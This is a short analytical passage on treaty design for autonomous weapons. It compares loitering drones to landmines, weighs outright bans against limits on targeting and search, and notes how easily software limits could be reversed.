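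For states like Poland or Finland, the closest equivalent to a mine is probably a drone that finds and attacks vehicles after losing its radio link. Like a mine, it lets a smaller army hold a long border against a larger army. If a treaty banned that drone outright, these states would probably refuse to join, or would leave when they felt threatened. They could more easily accept a ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people, or a limit on how far and how long a drone may search.

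States can also abandon a limit set in software faster than a ban on mines. A state that has given up its mines must buy or make new ones, and the treaty requires six months' notice of withdrawal, so its neighbours have warning. A state whose drone software requires a person's approval could remove that requirement overnight. That makes cheating easier, but it also makes joining less dangerous, because a government that found its enemy cheating could respond within days instead of rebuilding a stockpile.

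That insurance works only if the army has already built and tested the autonomous mode it promises not to use. A treaty that allowed armies to build and test such modes would attract more members, but they would all have autonomous weapons ready to switch on. A treaty that banned this work would be harder to join and nearly impossible to verify. The experts' September text, which no longer mentions design and development, is closer to the first kind.
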